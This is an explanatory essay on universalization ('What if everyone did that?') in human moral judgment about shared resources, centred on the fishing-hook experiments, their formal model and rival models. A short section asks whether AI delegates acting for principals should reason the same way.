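# Universalization in human moral judgment about shared resources, and whether AI delegates should copy it

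## Why people ask "What if everybody did that?"

Universalization is judging an act by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. People reason this way when they object to someone picking flowers in a public park, even though the park can easily spare one bunch. Philosophers have discussed this reasoning since at least the eighteenth century, but psychologists paid it little attention until recently. Much of what psychologists now know about it comes from people's responses to a story about a fishing hook.

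*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a small lakeside town where twenty vacationers fish at a rate the lake can sustain. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. The lake is unharmed if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John, one of the vacationers, would like to use the hook, and he knows from speaking to each of the others that none of them will. He would therefore catch more, everybody else would catch as much as before, and the fish would survive. Even so, many people who read the story think John should not use the hook, at least when they learn that the others also want to use it and are holding back.

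The lake is a commons, a shared resource that its users can together exhaust or spoil. John faces what Levine and colleagues call a threshold problem, in which an action harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do.

### Threshold, aggregation and coordination problems

Let n be the number of people who do the act, and let U(n) be the total welfare of everyone affected when n people do it. In a threshold problem, U(n) holds steady or rises slightly while n is small, because the few who act gain and nobody else loses. It then drops over a middle range, called the harm threshold, which runs from three to seven users on John's lake. Beyond that range it stays low and roughly flat, because more fishing does little further harm to a fishery that has already collapsed. Total welfare is at least as high with one user as with none, so U(1) ≥ U(0), but it is far lower with twenty,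 so U(20) < U(0).

With armed robbery, by contrast, U(n) falls steadily, because each robbery takes roughly the same amount from total welfare, whether it is the first in town or the fiftieth. Levine and colleagues call this an aggregation problem. In a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on, U(n) is high if nobody or everybody drives on the left, and lower in between because cars collide. A lone robber and a lone left-hand driver both make other people worse off, so anyone can see what is wrong with either act by looking only at its own effects.

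Real cases can be hard to classify. Levine and colleagues treat littering as an aggregation problem, in which each piece of litter does the same small damage. The philosopher Aaron Salomon, in *What If Everyone Did That?* (2025), treats it as a standard example of the opposite kind, because one more wrapper leaves a clean neighbourhood as pleasant to walk in as before. Which description fits depends on whether a single wrapper bothers anyone. If it does, the litterer has done a little harm, and we can object to that without imagining that everyone littered.

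People also find "What if everybody did that?" persuasive outside threshold problems. Levine and colleagues gave 150 adults twelve short stories of wrongdoing and asked which of four explanations were convincing. For threshold problems, 77% of responses accepted the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did that, and 20% accepted the explanation that the act harmed someone. For plain harms such as hitting a person, 90% of responses accepted the harm explanation, but 52% still accepted the "everyone" explanation. Threshold problems are a good place to study the question because it has the least competition from other explanations there.

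### What outcomes, rules and norms leave out

Outcome-based judgment, which judges an act by what it actually causes, has difficulty with John because his act gets him extra fish and causes no loss for anyone else. Ewing, in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?*, a paper from the early 1950s, collected cases with the same difficulty. A taxpayer reasons that he ought to keep his money because it matters a good deal to him and makes almost no difference to the government. A man of military age reasons that his enlisting will not shorten the war and may well get him killed. A voter reasons that one ballot almost never decides a seat. Ewing thought that hardly anyone would accept these arguments, and that the natural reply to each was to point to what would happen if everybody did the same.

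The usual first explanation of why tax evasion is wrong is that the evader sets a bad example. Ewing rejected this for two reasons. An evader who keeps his evasion secret sets no example. And the example does damage largely because people already think evasion is wrong, so that damage cannot be what makes it wrong.

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) offers a better repair, also using a fishing village. If several dozen villagers each take one fish too many, the stock crashes, although no villager can point to a fish that mattered. Kagan replies that some fish did matter, because the stock can recover only up to a certain point, and then one more catch tips it over. Nobody knows whose catch that will be, so each villager runs a small risk of causing the whole disaster. Suppose forty people each take an extra fish worth 1 unit to its owner, and the village loses 1,000 units if the stock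 crashes. Each person has a 1 in 40 chance of triggering the crash, so the expected loss from taking the fish is 25 units, for a gain of 1. In general, if n people act, with a total gain of g and a total loss of B, each act has an expected gain of g/n and an expected loss of B/n, so it is a bad bet whenever B is larger than g.

This is a serious answer for most real fisheries, where people do not know what others are doing. But it gives John no reason not to fish. He knows that he will be the only user, and harm starts with the third. His chance of causing that harm is zero, so someone who judges acts by their outcomes has to let him fish. Kagan mentions the "what if everyone did that?" test as another possible solution but does not pursue it, because it fits poorly with the idea that an act's own consequences decide whether it is right.

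Rule-based judgment, which checks an act against existing rules, also fails here because the hook is new and no rule mentions it. Often, though, a rule does exist. Levine remarks in MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* that societies make fare-dodging illegal rather than relying on passengers to think through what would happen if nobody paid. Universalization matters more when a situation arises before there are rules for it. The article's example is the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people had to decide about masks before many local governments required them.

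That leaves norm-based judgment, which means judging an act by how many other people disapprove of it or refrain from it. Levine and colleagues point out that skipping an election is legal and common, yet many people feel obliged to vote. The fishing story is less clear, because John's neighbours do all refrain from using the hook, and a reader might take that as a sign of a norm against it. But the number of people who refrain doesn't show whether the lake could run out of fish. The number would be the same on a lake that could never run out, where it is hard to see what John would be doing wrong.

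### Kant, Singer, Hare and Ewing

The best-known precursor of the question is Kant's categorical imperative, from *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant held that a person should act only on a maxim (the principle behind an act) that he can at the same time will as a universal law. In his example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the maxim would defeat itself because a false promise would no longer get anyone a loan.

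Kant asked whether a maxim leads to a contradiction when everyone acts on it, rather than whether the result is bad. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) stresses that an agent "can will" a maxim if they can consistently imagine a world in which everyone acts on it, whether or not they want that world. On the paper's reading, an act is permissible if it would still achieve its purpose there. John's use of the better hook fails this test because if everyone used it, the lake would have no fish left to catch. Someone who simply dislikes the thought of an empty lake would also reject the hook. Ewing thought that most people who ask "What if everybody did that?" are worried about consequences in this way and have no interest in contradictions.

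The American philosopher Marcus Singer gave the consequence version its standard name, the generalization argument. It holds that if it would be undesirable for everyone to act in a certain way, nobody ought to act that way without a special reason. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* credits Singer's 1961 book with making the term prominent and setting the agenda for rule consequentialism, the theory that right acts follow the rules with the best overall results. Singer also insisted that the harm done by everyone together can exceed the sum of the harms each person does alone. The economist Roy Harrod had already argued that a million lies told close together may destroy far more than a million times the trust that one lie does. In the notation above, U(n) therefore need not be a straight line.

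The English philosopher R. M. Hare defended a weaker principle in *Freedom and reason* (1963). He treated universalizability as a point of logic, meaning that whoever says one person ought to do something must say the same of anyone in a relevantly similar position. No substantial moral conclusion follows from this alone. Moral conclusions also depend on what a person is prepared to prescribe for every such case, including those in which he is on the receiving end. In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. If B says he ought to jail A, he has to accept that C ought to jail him. The exercise works because B can imagine himself in A's place. John has no victim to imagine himself as, because nobody suffers from his hook alone. The objection to it appears only when one pictures all the anglers using it at once.

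Ewing tried to show that if it would be wrong for everyone to do something, we can infer that it is wrong for one person to do it. If it is right for one man to withhold his taxes because his share makes no difference, it is right for everybody to whom that argument applies. It applies to practically all taxpayers, and it cannot be right for all of them to pay nothing, because the result would be disastrous. So it is not right for him either. A man with ten children to support has a different argument, which would excuse only a few people, so this reasoning does not rule it out.

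Ewing saw that the argument proves too much unless it is limited. It would be a disaster if nobody farmed, but it does not follow that everybody should become a farmer. He therefore added conditions, including that the act must involve some hardship and that its good effects must keep growing as more people join in. Levine and colleagues have a shorter answer to the same objection, which in their version is that society would fall apart if everyone became a dentist. Their 2020 paper describes people as imagining that everyone feels free to do the act. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and society survives because few people want the job. *What if everybody did that?*, an earlier conference abstract by Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, had described people as imagining that everyone in the actor's situation does the act. The change matters a great deal for John, because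 his neighbours may or may not want the hook.

Neither answer settles how to describe the act that everyone is supposed to feel free to do. Ewing worried about a Liberal voter who gets different advice depending on whether he thinks of all voters, all Liberals, or the Liberals in his own constituency. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that John's rule could similarly be that anybody may use the hook, that anybody named John may, or that anybody may on July 17. Ewing suggested taking the largest group whose members share every morally relevant feature of the case. That seems right but incomplete, because it assumes we already know which features are relevant.

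Salomon goes further and denies that the question could ever be the foundation of morality. A world in which nobody used violence would be peaceful, so a theory built on "what if everyone did that?" seems to forbid self-defence in a world that contains murderers. He concludes that the question expresses one particular complaint, that the person is unfairly making an exception of himself. Ewing also expected most people to fall back on fairness if pressed. The survey by Levine and colleagues only partly supports this. Participants accepted unfairness as a convincing explanation in just 32% of responses to the threshold problems, although the figure was 56% when a separate group judged the fishing story. Respondents may have seen the "everyone" explanation as a more exact way of making the same complaint, but the survey results can't establish whether they did.

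### Kohlberg's claim that the reasoning comes late

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that universalization required Kant's kind of abstract reasoning and that few people ever managed it. He described moral development as a progression through six stages. *Stages of Moral Development According to Kohlberg* describes the sixth as the stage at which people decide by abstract principles they have chosen for themselves, such as the categorical imperative, and value those principles for their universality and consistency. *Moral Development Theory* (Campbell and Christopher, 1996) traces this picture directly to Kant. Kohlberg held that people reach the fifth stage naturally "without formal moral theory", but he reserved the sixth for adults, typically those with philosophical training.

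The claim fitted an older view of childhood. According to Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985), Jean Piaget had found that children under ten or eleven regard rules as fixed and handed down by adults or by God. A child who believes this is unlikely to make up new rules about fishing hooks.

But Kohlberg assigned people to stages by the reasons they gave. Someone's judgments may follow a consistent pattern without that person being able to explain it, just as speakers follow grammar rules they could not write down, and a test of explanations will miss the pattern. Levine and colleagues looked at the judgments themselves and reported traces of universalization in children as young as four.

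### Delegates and principals

A delegate here is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. Suppose a delegate checks a clinic's booking page every second in the hope of a cancelled appointment. One delegate doing this won't slow the page down, but ten thousand will take it offline for every patient, including their own principals. Researchers have begun to apply the literature on human moral judgment to such systems. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* offers its version of Kant's test as a procedure for artificial agents, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites the fishing-hook study. The practical question is whether delegates should copy the human pattern of judgment so that other people who depend on a shared resource see the delegates' restraint as legitimate. Perceived legitimacy here means that affected people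 accept a decision as rightful, whether or not it is justified.

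## How the model turns interest and harm into a verdict

Levine and colleagues turned the reasoning about John's hook into a formula that predicts how likely people are to call his act acceptable. The prediction depends on how many people want to use the hook and what would happen to everyone's welfare if they all did.

### Imagining the freedom to act

In the model, people imagine everyone being morally free to do the act, because imagining everyone doing it would rule out becoming a dentist. The philosopher Derek Parfit (2002) found the same problem with one reading of Kant, which says an act is wrong if one person's success would prevent others from ever succeeding. That test forbids winning an Olympic gold medal. It also forbids becoming a doctor, since we cannot all be doctors and each person who becomes one keeps somebody else out.

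People are free to become dentists, but few do. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When it is not out of line to get out of line* that if everyone felt free to skip elections, most people presumably would, because voting takes time and effort.

An act's interested parties are the people who would do it if they felt morally free to, even if they never actually do. Their number is n_i. Suppose a lake can support seven people using the new hook. If three people want to use it, everyone can be free to do so and the fish will survive. If ten want to use it and all feel free to, they would empty the lake, so the model predicts that people will tend to think it wrong for any of the ten to use the hook, including whoever goes first.

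Parfit similarly distinguished two versions of Kant's test. In one we imagine that everyone believes an act is permissible, and in the other that everyone adopts the maxim or acts on it. People would not adopt every maxim they thought permissible, so the two versions can condemn different acts.

Parfit also gave an example in which the belief itself changes what happens. An assassin can reach a tyrant because the bodyguards, knowing that nearly everyone thinks it wrong to kill a ruler, have stopped paying attention. If everyone thought the killing permissible, the guards would be alert and the attempt would fail, even if nobody else wanted to try. Parfit meant this as an objection to Kant, since killing the tyrant might be right. But it also shows that counting the people who use a freedom can miss some of its effects.

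The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) notes that accepting a rule has consequences beyond compliance with it, such as the reassurance people get just from knowing the rule exists. Levine and colleagues' model leaves out these effects because welfare in it depends only on how many people act. This probably matters little for a fishing hook, since anglers' beliefs don't affect the fish. It would matter more for promises, which work only while people trust them.

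### The formula

As before, U(n) is the total welfare of everyone affected when n people do the act. The model compares two imagined worlds. In one of them everybody feels morally bound not to use the hook, so nobody uses it and welfare is U(0). In the other everybody feels free to use it, so all the interested parties do, and welfare is U(n_i). The formula turns the difference into a probability:

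P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n_i)) + β))

P(acceptable) is the probability that someone judges one person's act acceptable. The expression exp(x) means e raised to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The difference U(0) − U(n_i) is the welfare that would be lost if everyone felt free to act. A larger loss makes the exponential larger and the probability smaller. If that freedom would increase overall welfare, the difference is negative and the probability goes up.

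The parameter τ (tau) sets how strongly the loss affects the judgment. If τ is zero, people ignore the loss. If τ is very large, they switch from almost always accepting the act to almost always rejecting it once the loss passes a certain size. Levine and colleagues call τ the "temperature", which is confusing because a higher temperature usually means more randomness, and here a higher τ means less. The size of τ depends on the units of welfare, so if we multiply every value of U by ten, we have to divide τ by ten to keep the predictions the same.

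The parameter β (beta) is a bias towards accepting or rejecting the act when the two worlds are equally good. The formula then reduces to 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is 0.5 if β is 0, 0.73 if it is −1 and 0.27 if it is +1. A negative β therefore describes people who usually, but not always, accept an act that would do no harm if everyone were free to do it.

This formula produces an S-shaped curve called a logistic function, which is common in models of choice. People tend to pick the better of two options, but less consistently when the two are close in value. Levine and colleagues assume that moral judgments vary in the same way.

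### Four rival models

The outcome-based model uses the same curve but replaces U(0) − U(n_i) with U(n_a) − U(n_a + 1), where n_a is the number of people actually doing the act. This difference is the welfare lost when one more person joins in. Nobody else is using the hook, so for John it is U(0) − U(1), however many of his neighbours would like to use it.

The pessimistic outcome model replaces n_a with n_i, which gives U(n_i) − U(n_i + 1). Someone who reasons this way expects everyone interested in the hook to use it, and considers what John would add. This is close to Kagan's argument about the villager whose extra fish might make the stock collapse. One more hook is harmless if few people are interested. It is also harmless if a great many are, because the fish are then doomed whatever John does, so the model oddly excuses him when the lake's prospects are worst. His choice matters only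 when the number is in between.

In the rule-based model, the probability of acceptance is a constant p if no rule forbids the act and 1 − p if one does. It doesn't depend on the number of interested parties or the state of the fish. No rule covers the new hook, so the predicted probability for John is p in every version of the story.

The norm-based model depends on the share of people who disapprove of the act (n_p/n). Levine and colleagues print its formula as 1/(1 + exp(τ(n_p/n) + θ)), where θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1. They describe θ as the share of disapprovers at which a person becomes more likely than not to disapprove as well. The printed formula does not fit that description, because with θ at 0.5 and a positive τ, it gives a probability of only 0.38 when nobody disapproves, and lower values as the share of disapprovers rises. The description fits if the exponent is changed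 to τ(n_p/n − θ), because the probability is then exactly 0.5 when the share of disapprovers equals θ. The error does not affect their experiments, which rely only on U being absent from the norm-based model.

The number of interested parties, n_i, can still affect the norm-based model indirectly if readers take the neighbours' restraint as a sign of disapproval. They would then use n_i as a rough estimate of n_p, and acceptance would fall as interest rises.

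### A worked example

An example with invented values shows how these models differ. Let U be 0 for up to three users, fall evenly to −1 at seven users, and stay at −1 after that. Let τ be 3 and β be −1, and suppose nobody is using the hook yet.

If three people are interested, the loss, U(0) − U(3), is 0. The exponent is 3 × 0 − 1 = −1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so universalization gives a probability of 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If five are interested, U(5) is −0.5, so the loss is 0.5 and the exponent is 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the probability is 1/2.65, or about 0.38. If nineteen are interested, the loss is 1 and the exponent is 2, so the probability is about 0.12.

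The outcome model always gives a probability of 0.73, because U(0) − U(1) is always 0. With five interested parties, the pessimistic model uses U(5) − U(6), which is 0.25, so the exponent is −0.25 and the probability is about 0.56. With nineteen, the fish are already gone in both worlds it compares, so the difference is again 0 and the probability is 0.73.

The table also includes the corrected norm-based model. It uses twenty people, θ = 0.5 and τ = 3, and counts every interested party as disapproving.

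| Interested parties | Universalization | Outcome | Pessimistic outcome | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 19 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

Universalization depends on how low welfare would be if all the interested parties acted, so its curve drops across the harm threshold and stays down. Between three and seven interested parties, each additional one cuts the odds of acceptance by slightly more than half. The pessimistic model depends on how steeply welfare is falling at that point, so its curve dips inside the threshold and recovers beyond it. With three interested parties it has already dropped to 0.56, because John would be the fourth user. The norm-based curve slopes down gently throughout, with no distinct change at the threshold, because the model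 does not include the condition of the lake.

These figures depend on whether John counts as an interested party. By definition he should, since he would use the hook if he felt free to. But when Levine and colleagues describe their experiments, n_i is the number of other interested vacationers, so it is 0 when only John is interested and 19 when everybody is. If we add John to five interested neighbours, the imagined world has six users and the universalization figure falls from 0.38 to 0.22. With three neighbours it falls from 0.73 to 0.56, and with nineteen it doesn't change. The way of counting matters only near the threshold. Levine and colleagues did add one for John when they asked people how well things would go for everyone.

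The other imagined world is also idealized. It contains no users because it assumes that everyone who feels bound not to use the hook will comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that rule consequentialists should more realistically assume that some people will never accept the rules. If five anglers would use the hook regardless of what anyone thought, welfare in the constrained world would be −0.5, and with nineteen interested parties, universal freedom would lower it by only another 0.5. The probability of acceptance would rise from 0.12 to 0.38. So the model would predict more tolerance of John if people assumed some cheating.

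### Experiments that would tell the models apart

We can distinguish universalization from the outcome-based and rule-based models by varying only the number of interested people. When the number of interested neighbours rises from zero to nineteen, the universalization model's output falls from 0.73 to 0.12, while the other two models' outputs stay the same. Levine and colleagues designed their first fishing experiment this way.

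The same comparison is also evidence against the pessimistic model, which predicts 0.73 at both ends. Comparing zero with five instead would be a mistake, because both models predict a drop there and differ only in its size. Readers also learn from John's story that none of the others will use the hook, so anyone who reasons pessimistically has to disbelieve this. Levine and colleagues asked participants whether they accepted this premise and excluded those who did not.

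Changing the level of interest cannot separate universalization from the norm-based model, since acceptance falls sharply in both. The experimenter should instead keep the neighbours' interest fixed and vary whether the fish can run out. If they could never run out, U would be flat, and universalization would predict acceptance of 0.73 even with nineteen interested parties. The norm-based model would still predict 0.21, because the same people would be refraining.

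Levine and colleagues ran an experiment in which all the vacationers would be interested in using the hook but were personally committed to traditional fishing. In one version, the fish population would collapse if more than five people used the hook. In the other, there was no such limit. The vacationers did not know about the limit, so it could not have been their reason for not using the hook.

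Moving the threshold, which is the number of users after which welfare starts to fall, also changes the universalization figure but not the norm-based one. With eight interested parties, universalization gives 0.12 when the threshold is between three and seven, and 0.73 when it is ten. The norm-based figure is 0.57 in both cases.

The rival models' predictions also differ from one another. Announcing a ban on the hook would change the rule-based prediction from p to 1 − p but leave the outcome-based one unchanged. If John learned that four people were already using the hook, the outcome-based figure would drop to 0.56, because he would be the fifth, and the rule-based prediction would stay the same. If five neighbours are interested but all hold back, the pessimistic figure falls but the outcome-based and rule-based figures do not. With nineteen, the pessimistic figure is back at 0.73 and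 the norm-based figure is 0.21. One could distinguish the rule-based and norm-based models by having the neighbours say that they disapprove of the hook without making a rule against it.

The evidence in all of these tests is how acceptance changes between versions of the story. A single acceptance rate does little to distinguish the models, because changing β, p or θ can raise or lower a whole curve. For example, if 40% of people accept John's act when everyone is interested, any of the models can be adjusted to fit that rate.

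Averages can also mislead because people in the same sample may judge differently. Suppose half of them universalize and half look only at outcomes, with the invented values above. With nineteen interested parties, the average acceptance would be about 0.43, the same as if everyone universalized but cared less about the loss, with τ at 1.3 instead of 3. Even with five interested parties, the two samples would be hard to tell apart, with averages of 0.55 and 0.59. An experimenter can distinguish them by asking each person about several levels of interest, since half of the mixed sample should give answers that don't depend on the level. Levine and colleagues did this in a later experiment, which also gave them the data to fit τ and β.

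### What the model leaves open

The formula requires n_i and U, but people have to learn these values some other way. John learns n_i by talking to every other vacationer, and the story states the point at which the fish begin to suffer. We rarely have that much information about a real fishery or a real election. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a 2022 paper on how people judge exceptions to rules, suggests that universalizing is probably slow, deliberate thinking because it takes so much information and effort. Kwon and colleagues note that the fishing experiments left open whether people can work out for themselves what would happen if everyone did the same thing. In their own study, people watched characters in a video game queue for water, and a computer simulated what would happen if every character went straight for it. People's estimates agreed well with the simulation,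 but for the same map they also varied with whether people had just seen one character leave the queue with good or bad results. Such errors matter most near the threshold. In the worked example, mistaking five interested parties for three raises acceptance from 0.38 to 0.73, but mistaking nineteen for twelve doesn't change it.

The model also takes as given which principle people universalize from John's single act. With nineteen interested neighbours, "anybody may use the hook" leads to 0.12, but "anybody named John may use the hook" may leave no interested neighbours and lead to 0.73, so the choice of principle largely determines the result before the formula is applied. Levine and colleagues compare this to the general problem of induction, in which people must infer a pattern from too few examples. *Resource rational contractualism*, a later paper by Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman,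 offers part of an answer. A rule against stealing from a woman in a floral dress at a particular café on May 7 would never be wrong, but it would be useless because the situation is unlikely to come up again. "Don't do anything!" covers every situation but is wrong whenever something needs doing. Useful rules are more general than the first and more specific than the second, which counts against a principle for people named John. This still leaves open whether the right principle for the hook covers everyone on the lake, everyone who fishes for a living, or everyone with a family to feed, and each of these could give a different n_i.

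## Whether judgments follow the number of people interested and the harm

Levine and colleagues tested their formula with stories that stated how many people wanted the new hook and how many people would have to use it to ruin the lake, which people usually don't know. Participants then said whether it would be morally acceptable for John to use the hook. All the adult participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay.

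### Recognizing the explanation

The survey in which 77% of responses to threshold problems accepted the "everyone" explanation also covered plain harms, failures to help as many people as possible, and unfair acts. Levine and colleagues excluded 20 of the 150 participants for failing an attention check. The rest accepted the "everyone" explanation in 52% of responses to the plain harms, 33% of responses to the failures to help and 29% of responses to the unfair acts. For each of these other kinds of wrong, they preferred the explanation written for it. A second run of the survey gave similar results.

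The significance tests appear to count every response separately, although each person gave several. This makes the figures look more precise than they are, but the gaps are so wide that it hardly matters. A bigger limitation is that the survey told participants that each act was wrong and gave them four possible reasons. They might have disapproved of overfishing for some other reason and found the "everyone" explanation convincing only once they read it. To find out whether people actually judge this way, an experimenter has to vary how many people are interested, or how much harm they could do, and see whether the judgments change.

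### Changing how many people are interested

The first fishing experiment used John's original lake, where harm begins when a third person uses the hook. In the low-interest version, John's nineteen neighbours have enough fish and enjoy fishing at a leisurely pace, so none wants the hook. In the high-interest version, all nineteen would like to catch more, but each has decided against using the hook out of concern for the fish.

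Levine and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and excluded 394 for failing control questions about the story. Of those who remained, 76% accepted John's act when nobody else was interested and 44% accepted it when everybody was. These percentages combine the fishing story with versions about gathering mushrooms, hunting birds, trapping rabbits and collecting clams, which the researchers wrote to check that the result did not depend on fishing. They found similar results in all five settings.

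The drop in acceptance counts against the outcome-based, rule-based and pessimistic outcome models, which all predict the same level with nineteen interested neighbours as with none. It doesn't rule out the norm-based model, because readers could have taken the neighbours' restraint as a sign of disapproval.

MIT News reported that when others were interested but held back, John's use of the hook "was judged to be morally wrong". A little over half of the participants judged it that way, while the rest still accepted it. Others' interest shifted the balance of opinion by 32 percentage points.

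A separate group of 200 people, 60 of whom failed an attention check, read the high-interest story and rated explanations of why John's act was wrong. The "everyone" explanation convinced 86% of those who passed, and 25% accepted that the act harmed someone, even though the story presents it as harmless.

### Whether John might start a trend

People might see harm in John using the hook because they suspect his neighbours will follow him. Nineteen people who want the hook might change their minds and use it too when they see him catching a lot of fish, whereas people who don't want it have no reason to. Someone who cares only about actual consequences could therefore be more critical of John in the high-interest version without universalizing.

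The control question about whether anyone else would use the hook removes people who flatly disbelieved the story, but a person can answer "nobody will" and still have some doubt. Small doubts about each neighbour can add up to a serious worry about the lake, because two followers are enough to cause harm. If a reader thinks each of the nineteen neighbours has an independent 5% chance of following John, the chance that at least two will is about 25%. If each has a 10% chance, it rises to about 58%.

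In the children's version of the experiment, the actor is completely alone when he acts, so that children would not expect him to influence anyone. The best evidence on this point from adults comes from changing the threshold for damage, because small independent doubts matter much less when damage takes ten followers.

### Taking the limit away

The second fishing experiment tested the norm-based model by varying only whether the lake had a limit, while the neighbours' interest and their commitment to traditional fishing stayed the same. Levine and colleagues recruited 431 people and excluded 181. Of the remaining 250, 93% accepted John's act on the lake without a limit, and 51% accepted it on the lake with one.

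All four rival models predict no difference here. The same number of people refrain for the same reason, no rule applies, and one hook damages neither lake. Even if all nineteen neighbours were using the hook, John's would make no further difference. The paper's discussion gives the gap as about 35 points, but the reported percentages differ by 42.

The vacationers in this experiment do not know about the limit. Levine and colleagues replicated the result with vacationers who do know, and with vacationers who simply say that using the hook is wrong. The last version is a demanding test because, if readers cared only about the vacationers' opinion, they would have objected to the hook just as much on the lake that could never run out.

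A more elaborate norm-based account could still fit the results. The readers know about the limit even when the vacationers don't, and they may take a custom more seriously when it happens to protect something. The model the researchers tested leaves this out, because it only counts how many people disapprove.

An objection to free-riding could also explain the results of both experiments, if readers dislike seeing John profit from other people's restraint. On the lake with a limit, he can enjoy his bigger catch only because the others hold back, whereas on the lake without one he would catch just as much if they all joined in. In the low-interest version of the first experiment, nobody is giving anything up. But this may not be a rival explanation. To know that the others' restraint protects the fish, readers have to think about what would happen if everyone used the hook, so they may object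 to free-riding after they have universalized.

In the low-interest version of the first experiment, nobody else wants the hook, and in the no-limit version of the second, the fish can't run out. Letting everyone use the hook would do no harm in either case, so the formula with a single value of β gives the same figure for both. Yet acceptance was 76% in the first and 93% in the second. The comparison is rough because the samples and some of the settings differed, but it suggests that some people become more cautious when they read that the fish population could collapse, regardless of how many people are interested. If so, part of the 42-point gap in the second experiment comes from this general caution. An experiment that varied both interest and the existence of a limit could measure it.

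### Moving the limit

The third experiment varied how many users it would take to wipe out the fish. One group of participants read that up to four people could use the hook with no effect but that seven would wipe out the fish. The other group read that up to ten could use it with no effect but that thirteen would wipe out the fish. Each participant judged John's act six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 people interested, in random order. Levine and colleagues recruited 700 people and excluded 350 of them.

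The description of the study contains a few inconsistencies. It mentions seven levels of interest, but both it and the methods section list the same six. The upper end of the higher threshold is fourteen in one passage and thirteen in the methods section, though thirteen interested neighbours plus John make fourteen users. It is also unclear whether the fourth user on the more fragile lake is the last harmless one or the first harmful one. None of this changes the main predictions, because the researchers did not test any level of interest between two and seven.

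The models' predictions differ most clearly when seven or eight people are interested in using the hook. If everyone were free to use it, both lakes would keep their fish with none or two interested, and both would lose them with thirteen or nineteen. With seven or eight, the fish would die out on the fragile lake but be unharmed on the sturdier one. Universalization therefore predicts lower acceptance on the fragile lake at these two levels, while the rival models predict no difference. The pessimistic model also predicts none, because an eighth or ninth hook changes nothing on a lake that is already empty or on one that can support ten.

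Acceptance fell fastest where the number of interested people passed the threshold, which was higher for the sturdier lake. To test whether the threshold's location mattered, Levine and colleagues compared two regressions that allowed for differences between participants. One predicted acceptance from the number of interested people alone, and the other added the threshold's location and its interaction with that number. The second fitted better (χ² = 8.64, p = 0.013). If the location made no difference, an improvement at least this large would occur about 1.3% of the time.

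This is much weaker statistical evidence than the 42-point gap in the second experiment. Most participants gave the same answer at every level, and the regressions included them. The regressions also fitted gradual trends to what should be a sudden drop. Both choices would make a real effect look weaker. But the test shows only that the location of the threshold matters in some way. The claim that acceptance drops at the threshold depends on the shape of the plotted averages.

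Those averages do help with the worry about followers. On the sturdier lake, it would take ten followers to do any harm. If thirteen neighbours are interested and each independently has a 10% chance of following John, the chance of ten followers is practically zero. Even if each has a 50% chance, it is under 5%. Someone who thinks the neighbours decide independently would therefore have almost no reason to object at thirteen, yet this is where acceptance falls. But if a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that John's example will bring in everybody at once, the expected harm is a tenth of the harm from universal use, and it appears at the same number of interested people. The pattern of answers cannot distinguish that belief from universalization, so the control question is the only safeguard against it.

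Levine and colleagues also asked participants in this experiment whether a rule prohibited the hook. People were slightly more likely to say so when more of the neighbours were interested, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Their answers did not predict whether they accepted John's act (p = 0.97). This is some evidence that people don't infer a rule from their neighbours' restraint and then apply it, though it would be weak if only a few participants reported a rule.

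The table sets the models' predictions against the results of the three experiments.

| Change to the story | Universalization | Outcome and rule | Pessimistic outcome | Norm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else becomes interested | Acceptance falls | No change | No change | Acceptance falls | 76% to 44% |
| The lake acquires a limit while everyone is interested | Acceptance falls | No change | No change | No change | 93% to 51% |
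| The threshold moves down from 10–13 to 4–7 with 7 or 8 interested | Acceptance falls | No change | No change | No change | Location of the threshold matters (p = 0.013) |

In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on agreement-based moral judgment, Le Pargneux (2025) concludes that models based on rules, outcomes or norms cannot account for all the effects in these experiments. This is true of the models as Levine and colleagues specified them, but less certain for hybrid models, such as one in which a norm counts for more when it is useful, or one that weighs outcomes and includes some chance that everyone will follow John's example.

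### Using people's own estimates of harm

The stories suggest that welfare stays flat on either side of the threshold, but readers may imagine something different. Levine and colleagues therefore recruited another 300 people, excluded 18, and asked some of the rest how things would go for all the fishermen if 1, 3, 8, 9, 14 or 20 people used the hook. The scale ran from −50 (a lot worse off than if nobody used it) to 50 (a lot better off). The others answered questions about John's own prospects. If the groups were equal in size, only about fifty people rated everyone's welfare for each lake.

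These people thought that a few users would make things slightly better overall and that too many would make them much worse. Their curve sloped gently downwards on either side of the threshold, perhaps because they were unsure exactly how many users would be too many. And 14.6% thought that even one hook would leave the fishermen worse off. Anyone who thinks so has an ordinary outcome-based reason to object to John. But that reason is the same however many neighbours are interested, so it cannot explain why a person's answer changes with the number of interested neighbours.

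The researchers then fitted the universalization formula to the judgments twice, once with the flat-sided curve and once with the average ratings. Both fits used only the 27% of participants (about 95 people) whose answers varied. This selection guarantees some variation, but not that acceptance will drop at a smaller number of interested people on the fragile lake than on the other. The formula had to reproduce both drops with the same τ and β, so any difference it predicted between the lakes came from the welfare curves.

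To compare the fits they used the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which rewards a model for making the observed data probable and penalizes it for each parameter it has to adjust:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

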